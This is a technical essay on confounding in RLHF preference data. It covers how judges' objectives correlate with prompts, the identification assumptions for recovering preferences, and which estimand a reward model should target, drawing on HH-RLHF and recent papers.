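Combining the rounds also makes the responses informative about the judge's objective. In this example, helpfulness judges wrote 10% of the risky prompts in the old round and 25% in the new one. For a risky prompt, an answer in the new version's style therefore makes it more likely that the judge cares about helpfulness, even though judges did not influence the responses. The weights in the mixture formula are again P(c | x, y, y'). Recording the model version removes this dependence on the responses, but the objective and prompt are still linked within each round.

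The model matters more directly if it changes who keeps using the system. Suppose half of the helpfulness judges leave because the model refuses too much, and the rest behave as they did at ρ = 0.9. Safety judges now make up two thirds of the users and about 95% of those who write risky prompts. The pooled preference for compliance falls from 0.18 to 0.14. Randomly assigning prompts to the remaining users would give 0.37 rather than 0.50, so it would no longer recover the preferences of the original population. In the graph, the model version V now has an arrow to C, and it affects the label through C without going through the triple. Across rounds, V is therefore a common cause of the treatment and the outcome, unless the developer records C.

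There is some evidence that dissatisfied users leave. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025) examined whether users of Meta AI, the chat assistant, were still active 8 to 14 days after their first day. A 10-percentage-point increase in a user's first-day thumbs-down ratio was associated with 7% lower odds of staying, after controlling for several measures of first-day use. The same increase in the thumbs-up ratio was associated with 5% higher odds. These associations are modest and don't show whether the people who left had different objectives from those who stayed.

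If they do differ, the loss can compound. *Emergent specialization from participation dynamics and multi-learner retraining* (2022), a theoretical study, describes a service that predicts young customers' tastes badly. Young customers leave, so the service has less data about them, and its next version gives them less weight.

In *Political Sorting Can Drive AI Models Apart Through User Feedback*, Törnberg, Heseltine and colleagues (2026) study a similar process across competing models. They draw on an experiment in which Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose Grok, and Democrats were more likely to choose Claude, even when correct answers earned them money. To see how such sorting could affect models, they fine-tuned two copies of the same model on synthetic feedback derived from opinion surveys. Democrats supplied 90% of the feedback for one copy, and Republicans supplied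 90% for the other. Both copies trained on the same questions and candidate answers.

On 160 new questions that divide the parties, the two copies gave different answers 12% of the time for Mistral-7B, 21% for GPT-OSS-20B and 41% for Qwen2.5-1.5B. Some of this may be random variation between training runs, but the average difference went in the expected political direction in all five runs for each model. Because the questions were identical, the experiment isolates P(c), the mix of people, from any link between people and prompts. It is good evidence that changing the audience can change a model. But the 90/10 split is a deliberate stress test, and Törnberg and colleagues only simulated the full loop in which the changed models attract different users.

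### Disagreement without confounding

A useful test for any suspected case of confounding is whether the problem would disappear if a researcher assigned prompts at random and changed nothing else. If it would, it came from users choosing their own prompts. Several problems that people discuss alongside confounding would remain under random assignment.

Disagreement among users can come from hidden context, the term *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses for anything that affects people's labels but isn't an input to the reward model. Its main example is an assistant that helps high school students apply to college. Most of the assistant's users come from high-income families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students. The assistant learns to leave the grant out, which slightly helps the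 majority and badly hurts the students who need the money.

Suppose that 80% of students have high incomes and lose 1 unit of utility from a paragraph about the grant, while the other 20% gain 10. Including the paragraph raises average utility by 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 1.2, but 80% of labels favour leaving it out. Income is hidden context here but not a confounder, and a lottery would change nothing, because the harm comes from counting the majority's mild preferences the same as the minority's strong ones.

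Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a pooled reward model trained on such data ranks responses by their Borda count, the average probability that a response beats the alternatives. Their theorem assumes unlimited comparisons between randomly chosen pairs, with the same distribution of hidden contexts behind every pair.

Borda count can fail to choose the response that wins every head-to-head majority vote. Suppose 60% of people rank three responses P, Q, R in that order, and 40% rank them Q, R, P. P beats both Q and R by 60 to 40, so its average win rate is 60%. Q gets only 40% against P, but everyone prefers it to R, so its average is 70% and the reward model scores it highest. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) describes this failure as a known weakness of Borda count, which standard preference training inherits.

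Without R in the data, P comes first. The ranking of P and Q therefore depends on what else the model happened to generate, even though nobody's preferences or prompts have changed. *Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) makes the related point that a reward model depends on the responses in its training data, so it goes out of date when the policy changes. The paper proposes a preference model that takes both responses as input and predicts the choice directly, which in the ideal case removes this dependence. But a preference model would still average over whoever judged each prompt. On the risky prompts at ρ = 0.9, it would learn 0.18, like any other pooled model.

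HH-RLHF contains both disagreement and confounding, which makes results from it hard to interpret. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained one reward model on the helpfulness half, one on the harmlessness half and one on both, then tested all three on jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model. The helpfulness model scored the harmful response above the safe one for 52% of these prompts, the harmlessness model for 4% and the combined model for 25%. Siththaranjan and colleagues attribute the combined model's failures to competing objectives and the Borda rule. But their theorem assumes that the mix of objectives is the same for every comparison, and in HH-RLHF the mix depends heavily on the prompt. The 25% may reflect that dependence as well as the disagreement, and the experiment doesn't separate the two effects.

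Confounding can make disagreement harder to see. In the example with risky prompts, the lottery produces an even split, an obvious sign that something unrecorded divides the judges, but at ρ = 1, 90% of them agree. A developer who looks for hidden context by checking for inconsistent labels would find the fewest inconsistencies where the prompt best predicts the objective.

### Length and other features of the response

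A reward model may also credit the wrong feature of a response. Suppose one person judges every answer and cares only about accuracy, and accurate answers tend to be longer. The reward model may learn to reward length. Only one objective is involved, so C can't be a common cause, and assigning prompts at random wouldn't help. The developer would need to compare answers that differ in length but not in accuracy, which is the idea behind several methods for reducing length bias.

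Sometimes people really are swayed by presentation. *MedArena* (2026), which compares language models using clinicians' preferences, adds style to the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula:

P(model A's answer wins) = σ(skill of A − skill of B + weighted sum of style differences).

The style differences cover length, headers, lists, bold text and citations. *MedArena* calls this a confounder analysis, but in the graph for preference data, length and formatting belong to Y and Y'. They are parts of the treatment, not common causes of the treatment and the label.

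The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A doctor's preference for technical terms is real, and removing it from the reward model would make the model worse for doctors. The mistake in the medical example is to apply that preference to a layperson who asks a technical question. It can be hard to tell which problem a dataset has. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government website for comparing language models, concludes that with open-ended prompts, bias from the style of an answer is difficult to separate from what users genuinely prefer.

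### Selective feedback

Most people who use a chat assistant never rate its answers, and those who do aren't a random sample. In *CausalRM*, Wang, Pan and colleagues (2026) consider reward models trained on clicks, copies and upvotes. Users tend to give this feedback on responses they feel strongly about, so the responses in the training data differ from those the reward model will later score. *CausalRM* reweights the data using the estimated probability that a user gives feedback on a response.

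Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write the problem as

observed feedback = preference × action,

where each term is 0 or 1. A log records a copy only if the user liked the response and also took the trouble to copy it. The absence of a copy could mean that the user disliked the response, or that they liked it and moved on. Their test case compares factual questions, where people copy good answers into their notes, with open-ended conversation, where they rarely copy anything.

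Suppose users are happy with 80% of factual answers and 80% of conversational ones, but copy half of the factual answers they like and only 5% of the conversational ones they like. The log will show copies of 40% of factual answers and 4% of conversational ones. A reward model that treats every missing copy as a dislike will therefore greatly underestimate how much users like the conversational answers. This error can occur even if all users have the same objective, and assigning prompts at random would not change the copying rates.

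This feedback concerns one response at a time, so a term that depends only on the prompt doesn't cancel as it does in a comparison. The harm is still limited, because lowering the reward of every conversational answer by the same proportion doesn't change which answer to a given prompt ranks highest. The ranking changes if people copy some kinds of answer, such as blocks of code, more readily than others they like equally well, such as explanations. The size of this effect among real users is uncertain. Wang, Yang and colleagues simulated the decision to give feedback, using datasets that already contained explicit feedback on the responses.

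Selective feedback can also distort the mix of objectives. In the example with risky prompts, suppose a lottery assigns the prompts but safety judges are three times as likely to vote as the others. Safety judges then cast 75% of the votes, and the share preferring compliance is 0.30 instead of 0.50, because the lottery determines who sees a prompt but not who votes.

### Changes in the rater's state

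Finally, the same person may judge differently at different times. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, propose that stressful working conditions could shift what raters prefer. They call a sustained change of this kind a rater state shift. If s is the rater's state, the reward model learns the average

P(y preferred to y') = E_s[ σ(r(x, y | s) − r(x, y' | s)) ],

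which has the same form as the average over objectives. Suppose a rater prefers a warm, reassuring answer to a more measured one 40% of the time when rested and 70% of the time after hours of reading distressing material. If half of the labels come from each state, the pooled share is 55%, and the reward model favours an answer that the rested rater would usually reject. The rater has had one objective throughout, and random prompts wouldn't remove the shift. Hiring more raters wouldn't either, if they all work under the same conditions.

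Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk present this as a hypothesis with a plan for testing it, and they report no measured effect. Most of the public evidence of strain comes from content moderation and safety labelling, and there is less about people who rank a model's responses. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk use the term "rater state confound" whenever a label reflects the rater's state instead of a stable judgement of quality. Hernán and Robins define confounding more narrowly, requiring a common cause of treatment and outcome. A rater's state would meet this narrower definition if it also affected the prompts. For example, red-teamers who had grown upset might choose milder topics and also become quicker to reject a harsh answer. The state would then take the place of C in the graph, and recording each worker's task would not close that back-door path.

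## What must hold to recover preferences from such data

A developer must make assumptions about how the labels arose to infer E[L(x; y, y')], the preferences of everyone, from E[L | x, y, y'], the preferences of the people who judged a triple. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar adapt three standard assumptions of causal inference to preference data and add two more to handle the enormous variety of texts.

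### Who judges which texts

Consistency is the assumption that

L = L(X; Y, Y').

Consistency means that the recorded label is the person's potential outcome for the recorded triple. A study satisfies it if each rater works alone and the record contains everything the rater saw. It fails if raters favour whichever answer is on the left and the dataset stores the winning and losing answers without their positions, because the same record can then stand for two layouts that would have produced different labels. Neubrander, Tierney and Volfovsky (2026), in *The Confounder Trap*, call these hidden versions of a treatment. Consistency also fails if people influence each other, as on Reddit, where voters can see a comment's score before they vote.

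Unconfoundedness is the assumption that

L(x; y, y') ⊥ (X, Y, Y') for every x, y and y',

where ⊥ means "is statistically independent of". Take a technical question with a dense answer and a plain one. The people who saw these texts must be as likely to prefer the dense answer as the people who saw other texts would have been. Labels may still depend on the texts, since better answers should win more often. Fong and Grimmer, in *Causal Inference with Latent Treatments*, stress that the assumption is about who reads a text, not about what the text contains.

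*Causal Representation Learning with Generative Artificial Intelligence* (Imai and Nakamura, 2024) describes an experiment that satisfies this assumption. The researchers randomly assigned each of 1,886 voters up to four political biographies to rate, from a set of 1,246. HH-RLHF breaks the assumption if the developer ignores the workers' tasks, because workers who judged red-teaming prompts followed different instructions from those who judged ordinary ones.

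Positivity is the assumption that

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y') < 1 for every x, y and y'.

Positivity requires that every triple of a prompt and two answers have some chance of being judged. If a researcher fixes 50 prompts, writes two answers to each and assigns the 50 triples to judges at random, positivity holds for those triples. It fails in a product whose filter blocks certain requests before anyone can compare answers to them. It also fails if the model always gives the same answer to the same prompt, because every other answer then has probability zero.

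Kobalczyk and van der Schaar's Proposition 1 is that, under these three assumptions, the observed share equals the share a developer wants. The proof takes two steps:

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L(x; y, y') | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y']

= E[L | X = x, Y = y, Y' = y'].

The first step restricts the average to people who saw the triple. Unconfoundedness ensures that this doesn't change the average, and positivity ensures that such people exist. The second step replaces their potential outcome with the label they gave, which consistency permits. In the example with risky prompts and a matching rate of 0.9, the first step fails because the left side is 0.50 and the right is 0.18.

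### Why only reward differences can be recovered

A quantity is identified if unlimited data of the same kind would determine its value exactly. Under the Bradley-Terry-Luce formula, the share p = E[L | x, y, y'] identifies the reward difference, which equals log[p / (1 − p)]. The two rewards themselves are not identified, because adding the same prompt-dependent amount to both leaves their difference unchanged.

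Besides Proposition 1, this result requires everyone to have the same reward function. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) shows that when people's rewards differ, nobody can learn the average reward from anonymous comparisons. Suppose 20% of people value y above y' by 4.60, and the other 80% value it below y' by 0.50. The first group chooses y 99% of the time and the second about 38% of the time, so the labels split evenly and the formula gives a difference of 0. The true average difference is 0.2 × 4.60 − 0.8 × 0.50 = 0.52. If everyone were indifferent, the labels would split the same way. Assigning prompts by lottery wouldn't solve this problem, as with the Pell Grant.

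### Taking the objective into account

If people with different objectives C see different texts, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar replace unconfoundedness and positivity with versions that apply within each objective:

L(x; y, y') ⊥ (X, Y, Y') | C = c,

0 < P(X = x, Y = y, Y' = y' | C = c) < 1.

The second condition is overlap. The same two-step proof then works separately for each objective, and gives

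E[L(x; y, y') | C = c] = E[L | x, y, y', c].

A developer who wants the figure for the whole population can average these results over P(c), a calculation known as back-door adjustment.

In the medical example, C is expertise. The first condition holds if, among doctors, the choice of question is unrelated to how much a doctor likes jargon. It fails if cardiologists ask more technical questions and like jargon more than family doctors do, so recording only "doctor" or "layperson" may be too coarse. Overlap holds if doctors sometimes ask plain questions and laypeople sometimes ask technical ones.

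One of the two ways data collected from users can fail is by not recording C, here the judge's expertise. Suppose many laypeople ask technical questions, but the records don't show who they are. The data contain all the needed combinations of expertise and prompt, but the developer can't condition on C, so unconfoundedness fails. Recording each judge's expertise would solve the problem.

Overlap fails when a judge's objective determines the type of prompt, as in HH-RLHF, even if the records include every judge's objective. The data then lack judgements made under one objective on the prompts tied to another, and better records or more comparisons of the same kind would not supply them.

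*What Does Disagreement Mean?* (Saravanan, Salla and Kota, 2026) proves that anonymous binary labels are not enough to detect an unrecorded objective. An even split can come from people who are all indifferent, from two camps with fixed opinions, or from people who would rather not choose but have to. Someone who has only the labels can't tell these cases apart, however many labels there are.

Asking the same person twice about the same pair does reveal the camps. Code each choice as +1 or −1, and define persistent disagreement as the variance, across people, of each person's average answer. Saravanan and colleagues show that

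persistent disagreement = 2 × (D₂ − D₁),

where D₂ is the chance that two different people disagree and D₁ is the chance that one person gives two different answers. When a lottery assigns the risky prompts, half the judges prefer compliance 90% of the time and half prefer it 10% of the time. Two people then disagree with probability 0.50, and one person contradicts themselves with probability 2 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.18, which gives a persistent disagreement of 0.64. (The formula assumes that a person's second answer doesn't depend on the first. People who remember what they said will look more consistent than they are.)

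This check fails where confounding is strongest, as does a search for inconsistent labels. At a matching rate of 1, only safety judges see the risky prompts, so both probabilities are 0.18 and the persistent disagreement is 0.

### Two preference functions that fit the same data

Suppose the developer knows every judge's objective and the matching rate is 1. In one account of what people want, only the objective matters, so helpfulness judges prefer compliance 90% of the time and safety judges 10% of the time, whatever the prompt. In another, only the prompt matters, so everyone prefers compliance 90% of the time on ordinary prompts and 10% of the time on risky ones. The table gives the share preferring compliance under each account.

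| Judge and prompt | In the data? | Only the objective matters | Only the prompt matters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness judge, ordinary prompt | Yes | 90% | 90% |
| Safety judge, risky prompt | Yes | 10% | 10% |
| Helpfulness judge, risky prompt | No | 90% | 10% |
| Safety judge, ordinary prompt | No | 10% | 90% |

As with the summaries and stories, both accounts fit the labels equally well, even though the developer now knows everyone's objective. Another ten million records would only make the first two rows more precise. Any other numbers in the last two rows would fit just as well. A developer may find some of them absurd, since a person who worries about safety presumably still wants an answer when they ask for a soup recipe, but that judgement comes from knowing people, not from the dataset. A trained reward model will still output numbers for the missing rows, which depend on the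 network's design and what it learned before training on preferences.

The data do set some limits on the average. Half of all judges care about safety, and 10% of that half prefer compliance on risky prompts. The share among helpfulness judges is unknown and could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. If everyone judged the risky prompts, between 5% and 55% would therefore prefer compliance, a range too wide to show which response most people prefer.

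A few mismatched examples can change this. If a developer knew that one of the two accounts was right, a majority vote of five labels from helpfulness judges on risky prompts would identify it more than 99% of the time. Real preferences have many more possible forms, so real datasets need far more mismatched examples. Still, at a matching rate of 0.99, the problem is imprecise estimates, which a developer with enough money could fix by collecting more data. Getting the same number of mismatched comparisons as at a rate of 0.5 would take 50 times as many comparisons in total.

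### From exact texts to features

The examples so far have had only two types of prompt, but real prompts are strings of words, and a vocabulary of 10,000 words allows 10⁸⁰ strings of 20 words. A language model that samples without restriction gives every finite answer a nonzero probability, so positivity arguably holds for the answers, but no dataset will ever contain more than a tiny fraction of them.

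Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore move the assumptions from texts to features of texts. They suppose that there are two functions, gˣ and gᵀ, that extract everything relevant to the reward:

r(x, y) = r(zˣ, zᵀ), where zˣ = gˣ(x) and zᵀ = gᵀ(x, y).

Latent sufficiency requires any two prompt-response pairs with the same features to have the same reward, whatever their wording. The prompt features zˣ might include the topic and the kind of task. The response features zᵀ include length, style, and features that depend on the prompt, such as whether the response follows the instructions.

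One way to satisfy latent sufficiency is to generate the preference labels from chosen features. In one experiment, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar use a reward equal to one quarter of a response's truthfulness score plus three quarters of its instruction-following score, so those two features are sufficient by design. With human judges, they would not be sufficient if any judge also cared about tone. *How to Make Causal Inferences Using Texts* (2018) describes a somewhat weaker requirement: individuals may react differently to two texts with the same features, as long as the average reaction to both texts is the same.

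Latent positivity then requires only that every combination of features has some chance of occurring:

0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z'ᵀ = z'ᵀ) < 1.

A developer could satisfy this condition for topic and tone by having a model write both formal and casual answers to work questions and to personal ones. Data from ordinary use may nearly violate it, because models tend to answer work questions formally. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar also mention completeness and brevity, since few answers are both complete and short.

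Their Proposition 2 is that, under consistency, unconfoundedness, latent sufficiency and latent positivity,

E[L(x; y, y')] = E[L | Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z'ᵀ = z'ᵀ].

A developer can predict how people would judge an unseen triple by averaging the labels of triples with the same features. If the only features are whether the question is technical and whether each answer is dense, there are eight combinations, and a modest dataset could cover them all. But with ten yes-or-no features of the prompt and ten of each response, there are 2³⁰ combinations, or about a billion.

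When the objective also affects the prompt, every combination of features must have some chance of occurring under each objective:

0 < P(Zˣ = zˣ, Zᵀ = zᵀ, Z'ᵀ = z'ᵀ | C = c) < 1.

This condition, called latent overlap, is much weaker than overlap of exact texts. No helpfulness judge needs to have seen the particular red-teaming prompt that the developer is interested in, but some must have seen prompts like it in every respect that affects preferences.

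### The features have to be learned

Developers don't have a complete list of what affects people's preferences, so a model has to learn the features from the data. Leaving one out biases the result. Fong and Grimmer give an invented example in which researchers show campaign advertisements to people at random and measure how negative ads affect turnout. The ads also differ in whether they discuss policy, which the researchers haven't measured. Negativity lowers turnout by 5 percentage points in one kind of ad and by 11 points in the other. Each kind makes up half of the ads, so the average effect is −8 points. But only a quarter of the negative ads are of the kind that goes with higher turnout, compared with two thirds of the non-negative ads. Simply comparing turnout between negative and non-negative ads therefore gives an estimate of −10.7 points.

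Random assignment doesn't prevent this error, because it balances the readers but doesn't change the ads. A reward model makes the same error if it attributes the value of accuracy to length, and its predictions are reliable only while the two are correlated. As Fong and Grimmer point out, text has the advantage that researchers can measure any feature they think of. That advantage doesn't extend to the judge's objective, which may not appear in the text.

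Measuring both features doesn't help if they always occur together. Fong and Grimmer call such features aliased. In one study they discuss, researchers compared an appeal to ethnic or community identity with an appeal to recycle, to see which made people more likely to vote. Only the first text explicitly encouraged people to vote and mentioned the month of the election, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of the identity appeal. Aliasing was possible in about two thirds of the 29 survey experiments with texts that Fong and Grimmer found in two political science journals from 2015 to 2019. Researchers had usually written those texts for the experiments, and features are unlikely to be better separated in a model's answers to whatever users happen to ask.

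Including more features guards against omissions, but it makes overlap harder to achieve. *Overlap in Observational Studies with High-Dimensional Covariates* (D'Amour, Ding and colleagues, 2017) studies this conflict for binary treatments. Its results also apply to two objectives, because they concern only how well a set of features separates two groups. By Bayes' rule, overlap means that the features of a triple never reveal the judge's objective with certainty. In practice, estimates are reliable only under strict overlap, where each objective has a probability of at least some fixed η whatever the features. No classifier can then guess the objective correctly more than 1 − η of the time. At a matching rate of 0.9, guessing from the prompt type alone succeeds 90% of the time, so η can't exceed 0.1, and adding features can only lower that limit.

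This gives developers a simple test. If a classifier guesses the objective from the features with an error rate of e, then both objectives have a probability of at least α in no more than e / α of the examples. For instance, if a classifier is right 98% of the time, both objectives have a probability of at least 10% in at most 0.02 / 0.1 = 20% of the examples. In the remaining 80% or more, the developer has very little basis for comparing the objectives.

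D'Amour and colleagues also calculate how similar the two groups must be. Suppose each objective accounts for half the data, η is 0.1 and the features are uncorrelated. With 10 features, the groups' averages can differ by up to 0.84 standard deviations on a typical feature. With 768 features, the number Kirk and colleagues used to represent each prompt, the limit is 0.10. Strict overlap in so many dimensions would require people with different objectives to write nearly the same prompts on average. Real text features are correlated, which relaxes the limit. If a few underlying factors drive all 768 features, the limit need not shrink at all, which is the best argument for looking for a small set of latent features.

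Sometimes overlap only seems to fail. Gui and Veitch (2022), in *Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations*, consider whether polite emails get faster replies than rude ones. A researcher has to adjust for the topic and other parts of the email that affect both tone and reply time. The whole text includes these, but it also reveals whether the email is polite, so adjusting for all of it leaves no rude email comparable with a polite one. Gui and Veitch train a network to predict each email's reply time twice, once as if the email were polite and once as if it were rude. They then adjust for those two numbers instead of the text, which discards wording that reveals the tone but has no other bearing on the reply. The method still requires overlap in what remains. If every email about unpaid bills is rude, it can't recover how quickly people would reply to a polite one.

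Training itself can bring the problem back. Gui and Veitch also have their network predict the treatment, so that it doesn't lose information about confounders. Imai and Nakamura object because this pushes the learned features towards revealing the treatment completely. Gui and Veitch adjust only for the two predicted outcomes, which should limit the damage. Before training, Neubrander and colleagues hide the words that define the treatment, such as "loved" and "hated" in a product review. They warn against erasing everything that predicts the treatment, since confounders predict it too.

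The same idea can help with preference data. Suppose red-teamers usually typed in lower case and the other workers didn't. Capitalization would then indicate the objective, but it doesn't affect which answer anyone prefers, so a model can ignore it without losing anything relevant, and doing so improves overlap. If only the objective matters, as in the first account of the judges' preferences, the model can also ignore whether a request is risky, and latent overlap may hold even at a matching rate of 1. But if only the prompt matters, ignoring risk removes the one thing that determines preferences. Both accounts fit the data equally well, so a developer can't tell from the data which features are safe to drop. Using features instead of texts therefore makes overlap achievable only if the developer already knows something about what affects people's preferences.

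### What could weaken the requirements

Economists face a similar problem when they infer preferences from purchases. *Microeconometrics with Partial Identification* (2020) notes that unobserved attributes, such as a shortage of cash, may affect both what people want and which options they have. The remedies are richer data or restrictions on the model of choice. Both can also be used with preference data, since Kobalczyk and van der Schaar describe their assumptions as sufficient but not strictly necessary.

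Richer data can come from several environments, such as websites with different users. Suppose neither of two sites records its judges' objectives, but surveys show that safety judges make up 90% of those who judge risky prompts on one site and 50% on the other. The shares preferring compliance are 18% and 50%. If a is the share among safety judges and b the share among helpfulness judges, then

0.9a + 0.1b = 0.18,

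0.5a + 0.5b = 0.50,

so a = 0.1 and b = 0.9. The developer has recovered both groups' preferences without knowing anyone's objective. This works only if people with the same objective judge alike on both sites and the surveys are accurate. It also needs the mixes to differ. A second site where safety judges make up 90% of the judges would add nothing but precision.

Differences between labellers can also help to find the features. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025), in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees*, model each labeller's reward as depending on some of the latent features. They prove that, under certain conditions, a researcher can recover the set of features all labellers share, up to a reversible transformation. The rewards must be linear in the features, and labellers must differ enough in how they weigh them. The shared features are the right ones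 only if every labeller cares about all the legitimate features and no misleading feature affects every labeller.

Those last two conditions are a poor fit for users with different objectives. Doctors like jargon and laypeople don't need it, so a method that keeps only what everyone shares might discard a feature that matters to doctors. Ng and colleagues' experiments focus on another version of the method, for cases where the researcher can measure the source of the bias. This version keeps only features that are statistically independent of that source. If a developer used prompt type as the source, the method would discard any feature that varied with prompt type, including those people really care about.

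The other remedy is to assume a particular form for the reward and extrapolate. D'Amour and colleagues note that if a treatment has the same effect on everyone, researchers can estimate it where overlap holds and apply it where overlap fails. For preferences, a developer might assume that the prompt and the objective have separate effects that simply add up. Write Δ for the reward of compliance minus that of refusal. The assumption is then

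Δ(ordinary, safety) = Δ(ordinary, helpfulness) + Δ(risky, safety) − Δ(risky, helpfulness).

At a matching rate of 1, only two of the three terms on the right are known, so even this assumption isn't enough. Suppose the developer pays some helpfulness judges to look at risky prompts, and 60% of them prefer compliance, a difference of 0.41. The formula gives 2.20 − 2.20 − 0.41 = −0.41, which means only 40% of safety judges would prefer compliance on ordinary prompts. If those prompts are requests for recipes, the prediction is almost certainly wrong. The developer could check by showing ordinary prompts to safety judges, but the assumption was meant to make those judgements unnecessary.

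## Whether the reward model should undo the correlation

A developer who finds that prompts predict objectives has to decide whose preference the reward model should estimate. Statisticians call the exact quantity an analysis aims at its estimand. In the example with risky prompts and a matching rate of 0.9, three estimands give very different shares preferring compliance to refusal:

- The askers' preference, E[L | x, y, y'], is the share among the people who actually write and judge such prompts. It is 0.18.
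- The preference under an objective, E[L(x; y, y') | C = c], is the share among people with that objective if all of them judged the prompt. It is 0.90 for helpfulness and 0.10 for safety.
- The population average, E[L(x; y, y')], is the share among everyone, whatever they would normally ask. It is 0.50.

A pooled reward model estimates the askers' preference, so leaving the correlation in means accepting 0.18 as the estimate. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar recommend estimating the preference under each objective, because a model tuned to an average may serve some groups badly. The 0.90 and the 0.10 can also be combined into either average, but they can't be recovered from a single average.

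Calling the correlation spurious doesn't settle which estimand to use. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The Pragmatic Frames of Spurious Correlations in Machine Learning*, reviewed 65 papers and found that very few relied on a formal causal definition. Researchers objected to correlations that were irrelevant to the task, failed on new data, weren't something a human would use, or did harm. Some non-causal correlations are useful. The tide and the brightness of the night both follow the phase of the moon, so brightness can predict the tide fairly well, even though changing one wouldn't change the other. A prompt's wording may predict what the asker wants in the same way.

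### The case for leaving it in

The argument for keeping the correlation assumes that prompts carry information about what the asker wants, that future askers will resemble past ones, and that the aim is to satisfy the asker. If all three assumptions hold, past askers' preferences are the right forecast of what future askers will want, and removing the correlation would satisfy fewer people. A model that refuses every risky prompt gives askers the response they prefer 82% of the time, compared with 50% for a model that complies with a random half of those prompts.

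Prompts carry information about the user. A pharmacist who hears a question in clinical terms assumes the asker has some training and answers accordingly. If an assistant knows nothing else about the user, ignoring the wording means ignoring the only evidence it has.

Users are also well placed to judge the answers. Cai and Li (2025), in *Users as Annotators*, argue that users are the best judges of responses to their own queries, which may cover subjects that hired annotators don't know. Judging for someone else is also difficult. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (2024) had human annotators infer how a described person would respond in 300 cases, and they were often wrong.

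The drawback is that users have no particular reason to label carefully. Cai and Li's remedy is to generate the two responses with different models, A and B, one of which is usually better. Let μ be the share of comparisons that A would win in the whole population, and let η be a user's attentiveness, from 0 for someone who picks at random to 1 for someone who always judges properly. Then

P(user picks A) = 1/2 + η(μ − 1/2).

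If A wins 74% of comparisons in general, a fully attentive user picks it 74% of the time, a careless one 50%, and a user halfway between them 62%. An expectation-maximisation algorithm alternates between estimating each user's attentiveness and updating its estimate of how attentiveness varies across users. The developer then drops the least attentive users' labels.

Cai and Li tested this on 400 simulated users with 50 comparisons each, using a reward model in place of an attentive person. They trained a model with DPO and measured how often its answers beat those of the original model. Across two sets of prompts and two assumed distributions of attentiveness, keeping the most attentive 80% of users raised this win rate by 1 to 6 percentage points. When both responses came from the same model, filtering made no difference, because attentive and careless users then both pick "A" half the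 time.

The method assumes that everyone draws prompts from the same distribution and treats the population's preference as the standard for a good label. This is hard to reconcile with the idea that users are the best judges of their own queries. Suppose A writes denser answers and wins 74% of comparisons overall. A layperson who reads carefully but prefers B's plainer answers half the time will appear to have an attentiveness of 0, and the filter will discard their labels. Cai and Li suggest grouping users or prompts by topic when people ask about different things. This wouldn't help when two people want different answers to the same question.

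Careful users are also inconsistent. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten participants repeated 75 judgements after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. Agreement was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. The sample is small, but it suggests that a single click is a noisy measure of even that person's own preferences.

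### Where the argument fails

A prompt can be informative on average but misleading about an individual. In the example, one in ten people who write risky prompts cares about helpfulness, and a model that always refuses gives those people the response they prefer only 10% of the time, compared with 82% overall. OpenAI's *From hard refusals to safe-completions* gives the example of a user who asks for the minimum energy needed to ignite a firework display. The user may be preparing for July 4th, doing a school project or building explosives, and more labels on that prompt wouldn't reveal which.

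Any rule that gives the same answer to everyone who types the same words will fail somebody. To do better, the assistant has to learn more about the asker, perhaps by asking a question. This favours estimating preferences under each objective, but the correlation is still useful. An assistant that knows both groups' preferences still has to guess which group it is talking to, and until it learns more, the best guess is P(c | x), which is the correlation itself. Keeping this guess separate from the preference estimates lets the assistant revise it during the conversation.

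The assumption that future askers will resemble past ones fails when new groups arrive or a new model changes what people ask. If safety judges make up a share s of those who write risky prompts, the share preferring compliance is 0.9 − 0.8s. Most askers prefer refusal as long as s is above one half, so a fall in s from 90% to 75% weakens the overall preference without reversing it. But if the developer starts selling the assistant to security firms and s drops to 30%, 66% of askers will prefer compliance, and the old reward model will rank the two responses wrongly for most of them. A developer who had separately estimated how often each group prefers compliance (0.10 for safety judges and 0.90 for the others) would only need to update s, provided the newcomers judge like earlier users with the same objective.

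Developers do not aim only to satisfy the asker. In its constitution for Claude, Anthropic says it wants the model to be helpful to the people it works with "as well as to society". Instructions for making explosives can affect bystanders who never see the conversation, and none of the three estimands measures the effect on them. Suppose 99 of 100 askers use an answer harmlessly and gain 1 unit each, while the last uses it to do 200 units of damage. All 100, including the attacker, prefer to get the answer, so every label favours giving it. Ignoring the attacker's gain, the average effect is (99 − 200) / 100 = −1.01 units per request.

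Better statistics won't supply the missing information about stakes. As with the Pell Grant, comparisons alone don't reliably show how much the labellers themselves stand to gain or lose. Training has to account for harm to anyone else in some other way, such as by instructing labellers to consider it.

### Averaging over everyone

The population average is appealing because it counts each person once, however many prompts of a given kind they write. Le and colleagues aim for it in their training method and treat departures from it as bias. It is a sensible target when everyone gets the same text, such as a notice on a government website.

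For the risky prompts, though, an average of 0.50 means a reward difference of zero. Reinforcement learning then leaves the relative odds of compliance and refusal unchanged, even though both groups of judges have strong preferences.

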